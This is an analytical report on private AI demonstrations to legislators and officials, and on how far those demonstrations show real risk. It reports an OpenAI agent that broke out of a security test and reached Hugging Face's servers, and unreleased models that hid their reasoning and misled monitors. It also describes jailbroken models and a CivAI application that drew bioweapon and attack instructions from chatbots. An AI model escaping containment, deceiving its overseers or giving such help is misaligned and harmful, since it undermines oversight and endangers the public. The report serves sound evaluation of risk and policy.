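The same month, on 21 April, OpenAI demonstrated its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Most of them oversaw day-to-day security work, so they were better placed than most legislators to tell a hard problem from an easy one. OpenAI had released the model to vetted users the week before and wanted government departments to join them. It was also starting to brief America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so that it could vet them and sign them up. The event was therefore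 a sales pitch as well as a briefing, though agencies that signed up would be able to test the product themselves.

Much less is known about the separate classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to House Homeland Security Committee staff later in April. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered new models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, OpenAI said the session was one of several it had held with congressional committees that week, in addition to one with the White House. Anthropic said it briefs congressional staff regularly. Neither the aide nor the companies said whether the staff saw either model working. Several committee members told reporters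 that week that they were alarmed by a different briefing, on jailbroken models.

Members saw Mythos itself on 13 May, at the demonstration of software flaws that a committee aide later described. A second unnamed person told GovExec that the discussion covered computing power, keeping advanced chips from China, safeguards, and the risks to water systems and local governments. Members also asked whether Anthropic's lawsuit was affecting talks about the use of its models in federal agencies. The agencies they asked about included CISA, which reportedly still lacked full access to Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed the agency's staff before the release.

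Six weeks later the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, gave Punchbowl News a more dramatic account, apparently of the same session. He said Mythos had robbed a bank on Anthropic's instructions and could then find the vulnerability and fix it. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relayed the interview.

His version and the aide's could both be accurate, but they would give very different impressions. The target in Anthropic's demonstration to the congressional committee was presumably a simulation or a copy of a bank's systems. If Anthropic's staff built a practice bank and planted a known flaw in it, the demonstration showed that Mythos can carry out the steps of a theft in sequence, but it showed much more if they copied a working bank's defences. Neither account makes clear which they did. The claim that Mythos could fix the flaw would have been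 easier to test, because the presenters could have run the same attack again after the repair.

Garbarino also described a model that produced a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker in 30 seconds. Raw Story presents this as part of Anthropic's demonstration, but the passage it quotes from Punchbowl refers only to "one unspecified model". The committee had watched jailbroken models a few weeks earlier, so the plan may well have come from one of those. His account shows that the model was fast and didn't refuse, but not that the plan would have worked or was any better than what a kidnapper could have put together without AI.

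Garbarino also warned that people with access to Mythos could shut off a gas pipeline, or raise the chlorine in a town's water supply, from home. Nobody has reported that Anthropic showed the committee an attack on a pipeline or a waterworks. He was extrapolating from a bank to industrial equipment. The worry is reasonable, but the systems differ, and success against one is weak evidence of success against the other. The aide's call to get such models to federal agencies urgently also went beyond the demonstration. Seeing Mythos find a flaw is good evidence that it would help defenders, but it doesn't show how soon an adversary will have a similar model.

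"I'd say 95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on," Garbarino said. The figure was obviously a guess, but it suggests he left the demonstration thinking he was one of the few who did understand. That makes it more important to know exactly what he saw.

### Previews of the next models

OpenAI spent about a month in early summer previewing GPT-5.6 to government agencies, including while Altman was in Washington in early June, according to a report in The Information that relied on one person familiar with the matter. Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model* summarised the report. Altman then told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a limited release. In this case, officials could act on what they had learned because they had a say in who got the model.

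On 21 July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that Sam Altman would return the following week to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next family of models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) quotes Lehane as promising "really interesting capabilities", particularly for work. The same day, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on GPT-5.6 had broken out of a security test and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had briefed the administration on the incident before announcing it publicly, according to an unnamed person cited in GigaLaw's *OpenAI Says AI Software Breached Security, Hacked Tech Firm*.

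Altman met several senators on 29 July, a week after they learned that one of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. They included the Republicans Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted and the Democrat Raphael Warnock. According to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026), he said afterwards that they had discussed the hack "a little bit", but that it wasn't the focus. They spent most of the meeting on OpenAI's next products. He was also due to see Senator Mark Warner, whose spokesperson wouldn't say what was on the agenda. Altman said he was having many other meetings about the breach, which may have been thorough, but he didn't say with whom.

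In September, at a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina, Altman told Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" that OpenAI would soon have far more capable models. He gave no demonstration, but he was probably right, given how fast models had been improving. The administration was reviewing at least one of the coming models, GPT-6 Astra, under a voluntary arrangement that Altman called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could say that the models after Astra were getting any outside review.

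President Trump was probably the most powerful person to take part in one of these sessions. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to him about press reports that he had "spent hours" talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, while meeting Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* explains Raskin and Garcia's argument that the president's prompts and the chatbot's answers count as official records under the Presidential Records Act. If they are right, a transcript of the session should exist, and it would be a better record than exists for nearly any other private encounter between an official and an AI system.

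In November, more than two dozen employees told Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that were hard to control. Some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relayed the report, along with Representative Greg Casar's demand that the public hear from these employees directly. Like the committee aides, the employees were anonymous, but they had used the models and described failures that a company would have little reason to include in a demonstration.

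### Who the accounts come from

| Session | Who described it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT dinner, May 2023 | Lieu, Johnson and Khanna by name; one unnamed attendee | Little that matters, since the product was public |
| Strawberry, summer 2024 | One unnamed person | Which officials attended and what the system did |
| Agent preview, January 2025 | Journalists; Cass | How often the agent failed |
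| Mythos briefings before release, 2026 | An unnamed company official; Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who confirmed talks | The dates, and whether anyone saw the model run |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | OpenAI executives; an unnamed source | The tasks, and which agencies attended |
| Classified staff briefings, April 2026 | A committee aide; both companies | Almost everything the companies said |
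| Live Mythos demonstration, May 2026 | An aide and a second unnamed person; later Garbarino | The target, the number of attempts and the safeguards |
| Altman's meetings with senators, July 2026 | Altman; Lehane beforehand | The agenda, and whether he showed them a model |

Most of these people had some reason to speak well of the session, since a company wants to look responsible and a committee's staff want the committee to look well informed. The second person who spoke to GovExec called the May demonstration "productive". The White House used the same word for an April meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Altman used it for the review of Astra. Named legislators are more useful sources because reporters can ask them what they meant. Even so, Garbarino's account is at least third-hand by the time it reaches a reader of Raw Story, and by then it is no longer clear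 which model planned the kidnapping.

The record also comes almost entirely from Washington, and from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was due to lobby policymakers there in July 2026, but there is no account of him showing them a model. Google may hold fewer private demonstrations, or fewer people may have talked about them.

### The capture objection

Critics of these sessions worry about regulatory capture, in which public policy comes to serve an industry's interests rather than the public's. This can happen without lies or bribes, because the officials who write the rules learn the subject from the companies that will have to follow them.

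Sarah West made this criticism after the 2023 dinner. She is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and had been a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission. At the Senate hearing the next day, lawmakers treated Altman far more gently than they had treated the heads of Facebook and Google. West took this as a sign of how well intimate events like the dinner work. She also objected to the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp, which she thought technology executives encouraged. She called it "a convenient narrative" that shifts accountability from elected officials to the industry that profits.

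One senator at the hearing asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer rules for the industry, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio. Altman was proposing that the government license the most powerful models. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told the Times that Altman was a "stakeholder" as well as an expert, and that licensing and testing could benefit established companies like his.

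*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, explains that AI is especially exposed to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who are "not disinterested". The paper adds that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may make capture more likely. A frightening demonstration could therefore help a company even if it leads to regulation, as long as the company helps write the rules.

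Academics also study capture in AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which looks at how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Kevin Wei and three colleagues. Interviews are a good way to learn which kinds of influence people close to policy worry about, but they are much less suited to establishing that a particular dinner changed a bill.

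Nobody has established that for the 2023 dinner. The fear then was that OpenAI would use licensing to shut out smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades, and that many other groups, from lawyers to the healthcare industry, would also try to sway a central AI regulator. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told the Senate that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2026 OpenAI was backing a proposal in Massachusetts to put extra duties on the biggest developers, which seems unlikely to shut out small ones.

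A broader objection remains, which is that private access to lawmakers would help OpenAI argue for whatever suits it at the time, which could be strict licensing one year and light regulation another. Looking at what the company asks for can't test this objection, because almost any request would fit it. It would be better to compare what officials propose with what companies had privately suggested. In July 2026, for example, the administration was considering a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input. The plan resembled one that Hassabis had outlined the week before. He may have influenced the officials, they may have influenced him, or both may have borrowed from the same earlier ideas.

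Access doesn't guarantee results either. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) suggested in April that the executives' sweeping policy proposals might be "pipe dreams", given how often Congress has stalled on technology bills. West's criticism still applies, because an industry that wants few rules can benefit when Congress admires its executives but passes no legislation.

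### The companies' reply

The companies argue that the government needs to know what their models can do, and that only they can tell it. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," Clark said of Mythos in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model*. Cyber Daily reports that he promised Anthropic would brief the administration on its next models too. OpenAI made a similar case in 2023, telling the Times it wanted to bridge the knowledge gap between Silicon Valley and Washington.

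For an unreleased model this is hard to dispute. If Anthropic had not told officials about Mythos, they would have learned about it on the day of the announcement or later, possibly from an attack. Anthropic also had a good reason to brief them privately. Cyber Daily reports that 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched, so a public demonstration on real software could have given criminals a list of targets. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's decision to tell the administration about the Hugging Face breach before telling the public, because the public announcement soon followed.

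The reply is a much weaker defence of the 2023 dinner. ChatGPT was already public, so demonstrating it involved no secrets that required a private event. An academic or a critic could have run the same demonstration and been franker about the model's mistakes. Even when only the developer can show a model, others can help explain what the visitors have seen. A committee could bring its own expert to the session, or ask a bank that had tested Mythos what it found. In Semafor's *Debatable*, one contributor wanted AI governance to draw on academics, government, technical experts and voters, balancing the companies' knowledge with public oversight.

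In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers. Nat Purser of the institute told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as the models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

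The same article says lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, twice that week, once in private and once in public, about whether his conduct could have let advanced chips reach China. A committee could treat a new model the same way, examining the unpatched flaws in private and then asking the company in public how many attempts it took to find them.

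## Demonstrations of misuse by outside researchers

Researchers who want to show officials that AI could help someone commit mass murder have to stop before any harm occurs. They can show what a chatbot wrote, and perhaps some of the materials it recommended, but officials have to judge what would happen next.

An official might leave such a session believing that the model answers dangerous questions, that its answers are correct, or that a novice who followed them would succeed. Anyone in the room can confirm that the model answered, but only an expert can judge whether the answer is correct. Even an expert can't tell from the text how well a novice would do in a laboratory, so researchers have to test that by having novices attempt the work there.

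### The box of test tubes

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and the recipe came from an AI chatbot.

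Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seems to have prepared the box. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. The newspaper doesn't name the colleague, but the two accounts almost certainly describe the same box.

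The box is good evidence that ChatGPT answered Esvelt's questions. The New York Times also calls the instructions accurate. Esvelt was well qualified to judge that, though the article doesn't mention an independent check.

But the box didn't show that a novice could make the virus. A professional genetic engineer chose the questions, filled the tubes and would probably have noticed a wrong answer. The pieces were still unassembled when they reached the White House, and a beginner would probably fail to assemble them. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Can't quite develop that dangerous pathogen?* similarly argues that someone with a genetic sequence and a list of suppliers is still several substantial steps from a working virus.

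The contents may have revealed as much about the suppliers as about the chatbot. If Esvelt bought them commercially, the box showed that a customer could get the ingredients with or without a chatbot's advice. An official alarmed by the box therefore had a reason to look at the rules for selling DNA as well as the rules for chatbots. However, a supplier might treat an order from an MIT scientist differently from a stranger's.

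Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models since February 2023, at first for Anthropic. He described the work that December in a statement to a Senate forum on AI, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). His staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a model's answer varies from one attempt to the next. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly every time. Repeating the questions gave officials some idea of how reliable the answers were, which the box of test tubes couldn't do.

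Gryphon also tested versions of a model that simulated what it could do several months or a year earlier. These did significantly worse, so Casagrande expected errors to become less of an obstacle as models improved. He wrote that if his team had done the study a year earlier, they would probably have concluded that the risk was low. He also wrote that a year after the study, models that could "truly aid misuse" might already be available, so he evidently didn't think the models of 2023 had reached that point.

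Casagrande was also careful when comparing AI with other sources of information. Gryphon worked with RAND, a research organisation, on an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a leading model and some with only the internet. The teams with the model did significantly better on the operational side, but not on the science. Few teams took part, and Casagrande called the finding preliminary. He wrote that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to establish how much AI could help someone misuse biology.

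### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging directive on AI published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to CSET, several sections, including those on testing what AI can do and on what developers must report, single out models that could help someone develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The order also contains measures on DNA synthesis, which CSET thought might surprise readers.

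The evidence that Casagrande's box influenced the order is mostly the timing and the subject. The order came from the same White House in the same year, and dealt with both the chatbot and the supply of genetic material. The New York Times calls the demonstration "stunning" but doesn't say that it influenced the order. Casagrande wrote his statement five weeks after Biden signed, and mentions neither the order nor the White House meeting.

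Other people were also briefing the White House about AI. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes how Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of the administration's AI strategy, met three outside experts that spring, including the former Google ethicist Tristan Harris. Reed was already starting to think people weren't alarmed enough. Officials were also experimenting with AI themselves. One cabinet member asked ChatGPT whether it knew how to make a bioweapon, according to a Politico report relayed in Business Insider's *Biden's cabinet wants to know if ChatGPT can make a bioweapon* (2023). Esvelt had been warning lawmakers about synthetic biology for years.

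The briefing may still have mattered, by persuading someone who doubted the risk or by giving officials who already wanted rules on DNA synthesis a story to tell their colleagues. A historian would need earlier drafts of the order, or an account from someone who helped write it, to tell which happened. It is plausible that the box contributed to the biological provisions, but no evidence so far shows that it caused them.

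Any influence was also short-lived. The Trump administration revoked the order and cast doubt on a 2024 policy meant to make companies screen people who order genetic material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Former officials told the newspaper that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

### CivAI's application

CivAI is a nonprofit that builds demonstrations of AI for policymakers and the public. Late in 2025 its co-founder Lucas Hansen showed a journalist an application that got popular models to give what looked like detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. The user could click a button to have the model explain any unclear step. CivAI had not released the application publicly, but it had given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, according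 to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*.

The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old by then. Companies had since made the safeguards on their newest models harder to bypass, so the demonstration couldn't show how the latest products would respond to the same requests. It did show that improving new models doesn't fix the old ones, which The New York Times found are often still easy to get. Anthropic told the newspaper that it directs some biological questions to an older Claude model because that model is less likely to provide harmful information. But when the reporters tried this with a question about a crop disease, the older model answered in detail.

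CivAI says independent experts in biology and virology checked the instructions and found them "by and large correct". This is better than no check, but the only account of it here is CivAI's own, and a mostly correct protocol can still fail because of one wrong step. Google told TIME that it couldn't verify the results because it hadn't been able to review the research, and the journalist, who isn't a biologist, couldn't verify them either.

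This is hard to resolve because publishing the answers for other scientists to check might help an attacker. CivAI could instead let a few outside experts read the full transcripts in confidence and publish only their verdict. The New York Times did roughly this when it showed seven specialists transcripts from Esvelt and other scientists. One thought some of the suggestions for spreading infection were "remarkably creative and realistic", and another said the logistical advice could help already skilled biologists. The companies replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm.

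CivAI had less evidence that a novice could succeed. Its other co-founder, Siddharth Hiregowdara, argued that people are wrong to expect AI to lack practical laboratory knowledge, since the models volunteered "tips and tricks". That shows the models can give some practical advice, but not that a beginner could act on it. Anthropic had tested this more directly, in trials where outside experts assessed how far a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't reach the company's threshold for danger. Both organizations had interests at stake, Anthropic in that result and CivAI in alarming people.

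This kind of demonstration can help officials question a company's assurances. Hiregowdara told TIME that senior staff at a congressional office were shocked by the application because lobbyists from a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that the company's guardrails prevented such behaviour. A single answer was enough to disprove this if the lobbyists meant all their company's models and CivAI was using one of them. If they meant only the newest models, both presentations could have been accurate. Either way, the staff could now ask the company which models its assurance covered.

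CivAI describes its evidence as "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible", because people can use the demonstrations themselves. It says it has given more than 100 briefings since 2023, on subjects from deepfakes to biology. Pluribus News lists staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, among CivAI's earlier audiences. Letting officials choose what to type protects them against a presenter who has rehearsed one perfect question, but an official without training in virology may still not know whether an answer about viruses is right.

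### Jailbroken models in the House

On 22 April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave House members a closed demonstration in which they could question AI models whose safeguards had been removed. Politico reported that the models came from the United States and abroad (republished by the House Committee on Homeland Security as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI*, 2026). According to Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*, members of Congress and NCITE's students typed in requests about attacks, explosives and other violence.

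NCITE also gave reporters an example from its research, in which it asked a model with safeguards and a model without them to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the other gave step-by-step instructions.

Representative Gabe Evans said after the session that members had seen what happens when someone asks a model without guardrails how to make a nuclear bomb, and that the models "gave answers to all of those things". Representative August Pfluger called it "really scary", because AI was supposed to have guardrails against questions about terrorising a school. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and that it "spit out an answer in under three seconds". The session was bipartisan, but Politico quoted only Republican members, so there is little in the article about what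 Democrats thought.

All three men said that the models answered, but none said that anyone had checked the answers. A nuclear bomb is an extreme example, because the greatest obstacle to making one is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which an explanation of the physics doesn't supply. Kidnapping requires no rare material or scientific training, so a plan could be more useful to a criminal. But for the same reason, a criminal could probably have worked out much of it alone.

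NCITE's comparison is more informative than a demonstration with only jailbroken models because it shows the effect of the safeguards. But it doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't include anyone planning the same attack without AI.

The presenters concealed the models' names, perhaps to avoid advertising them. This makes the demonstration harder to repeat, even though Representative Andy Ogles said most of the tools were available off the shelf. Without the names, members also couldn't tell how far these models lagged behind the best ones, which matters because a model that answers every question is less dangerous if it knows less.

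Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) describes a covert test of four leading chatbots by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The chatbots refused at first, but then gave investigators attack plans that the office judged viable.

The 30-second kidnapping plan in Punchbowl News's June 2026 report almost certainly came from NCITE's April session, where Garbarino had asked about kidnapping. Raw Story attributed the plan to Anthropic's live demonstration of Mythos. The House Committee on Homeland Security's account of the Punchbowl event, *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), lists NCITE's session in April and Anthropic's in May as separate events. In the remarks it quotes, Garbarino connects only the bank theft with Mythos.

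So the June report combined his memories of two old sessions rather than describing a new one. Nobody has explained how three seconds became 30, but it makes little difference to the risk, since a kidnapper could easily wait half a minute. The mix-up over the source is more serious, because it led readers to think that Anthropic's unreleased model had planned a kidnapping, when the model was probably one of the unnamed ones at NCITE's session.

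### What novices did in a laboratory

None of the three demonstrations tested whether a novice could follow a model's answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless materials in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with nobody to teach them the techniques.

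Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and using the cells and DNA to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. If one more person with AI had succeeded, the two rates would have been nearly equal, and with two more the AI group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, because so few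 people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The individual tasks suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which they had specified in advance.

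The trial is still the best evidence here on whether novices succeed, and it counts against the most alarming reading of the demonstrations. Its models were newer than the ones in CivAI's application and much newer than the ChatGPT that Esvelt questioned. They ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result. The models gave useful step-by-step help with growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. In 2023, Casagrande expected such errors to stop being a serious obstacle within about a year, but they were still one for these novices in the summer of 2025.

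RAND researchers have argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that a lack of hands-on experience protects society less than people assume. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and describe conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions. The conversations are evidence only that the answers were correct, and one bomber can't show how often amateurs succeed. But the trial partly supports RAND's argument. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues hadn't expected, and five completed the whole core sequence.

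Officials also can't treat 5.2% as the chance that a would-be attacker would succeed. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps as separate exercises instead of one continuous project. Someone working alone would have a harder task, because they would have to find equipment, buy ingredients and connect the steps. The demonstrations focused partly on purchasing. Esvelt's chatbot told him which raw materials to buy, and CivAI's application gave catalogue numbers. The trial couldn't measure whether AI helps with this, because participants were given their materials.

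The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Palacios, who doubted that an amateur could make a virus, told The New York Times that he was concerned about experienced people using AI. Casagrande likewise found that working scientists could get information from models about parts of weapons-making that their training never covered. A trial of novices can't rule out that kind of help, though helping experts would enable far fewer people to cause harm than helping novices would.

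The trial is also limited by the age of its models. The newest came out in August 2025, near the end of the study, and developers have released much more capable systems since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, partly because newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors and partly because users are getting better at working with AI. An official deciding what to do about the models of late 2026 would want the same trial repeated with those models and many more participants.

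The researchers also asked participants what they thought of AI. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. An official who has watched a chatbot answer a question about viruses but never had to act on the answer is in much the same position as the participants without AI.

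## Briefings by campaigners and scientists

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, relies on arguments instead of demonstrations. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, describes her meetings with them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and a sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She wrote the posts partly to help other campaigners, so they include awkward questions and early setbacks, but they give only one side's account of private conversations.

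### How a meeting runs

Two ControlAI staff usually give each briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. They start with a 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and show the lawmaker the list of signatories. García Martínez thinks lawmakers have little reason to believe such a claim from an unknown campaigner, but take it more seriously when they see that leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

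The staff then explain that engineers train an AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and can't fully explain the result. They may mention research on scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. They point out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft have to prove their products safe before they are used. They also bring press cuttings and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents in Britain wanted the same rule for AI.

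Finally, ControlAI asks the lawmaker to support a short public statement. Its supporters note that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and urge Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. The statement doesn't mention a ban, which ControlAI pressed for more directly in later conversations. A lawmaker could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely or opposing a ban.

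García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using products like ChatGPT for small tasks such as getting help with a speech. They were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. Her estimate is based on her impressions of people who agreed to meet her, so surveys with defined samples are a better guide to what officials in general believe.

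Lawmakers found several parts of the case hard to accept. Some suspected company heads of exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, give the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak out. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, though scientists with no commercial motive can still be wrong. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others were fatalistic, and asked how a government that can't get videos of suicides off the internet could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez took this as a reason to act before anyone releases the technology.

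A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A demonstration might have helped more than an argument. García Martínez jokes that seeing one robot do a backflip gives people a stronger feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch, though they would learn almost nothing about superintelligence from it.

Staff have a lot of influence over what a lawmaker hears because they filter information for the member. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. ControlAI tries out new arguments on staff because they ask more questions than lawmakers do and say more frankly what they don't follow. Early on, staff and some MPs misjudged the politics, telling the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians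 have since signed one.

### Counting supporters

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians took part in 126, and the other 14 were for staff only. Some of ControlAI's meetings were online. MPs made up 42% of her sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, reported in March that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries.

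ControlAI has published the share of British lawmakers who backed its statement after a briefing. A later figure comes from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

| Date | Denominator | Share who backed the statement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians briefed since late 2024 | About 1 in 3 |
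| January 2026 | UK lawmakers briefed since December 2024 | About 1 in 2 |
| May 2026 | UK lawmakers who met ControlAI and hadn't already signed (over 160 meetings in all) | 48.5% |

If a third of the first 70 signed, and half of the first 140, about two-thirds of the second 70 must have signed, unless some of the first group signed late. The briefings may have improved, but García Martínez also says that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, those supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Later signatures are therefore weaker evidence than early ones that the argument in the meeting persuaded the signer. ControlAI says British signatures also make it slightly easier to win support abroad.

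By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters. If each of the 160 meetings had been with one lawmaker who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would have produced about 78 signatures. More than 40 supporters must then have signed some other way, such as by email or before their meeting began. Dividing 125 supporters by 160 meetings would therefore greatly overstate what the briefings achieved.

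Even the 48.5% could come from a campaign that changed nobody's mind, because lawmakers chose whether to attend. Suppose only 70 of Britain's more than 1,500 parliamentarians were already worried about AI, and all 70 accepted a meeting, along with 70 others who were merely curious. If every worried lawmaker signed and no curious one did, ControlAI would report a success rate of 50%.

Real audiences are more mixed. Miotti says that ControlAI's staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risks and win their support, which suggests that the briefings persuade some of them. But a lawmaker who knows nothing about superintelligence may already want stricter rules for technology companies, which is most of what ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for. The statement's supporters also include people who knew the subject well, such as Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

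ControlAI has no comparison group of similar lawmakers who didn't get a briefing. It could create one fairly easily, since it can't brief everyone at once. If it chose at random whom to approach first, it could compare what the two groups said in Parliament before it approached the second group. Researchers have used random assignment in other studies of legislators.

García Martínez acknowledges that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she looks at what they do, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. This is sensible, but signing can also be a courtesy, particularly once a hundred colleagues have done it, though the earliest supporters probably took more of a risk.

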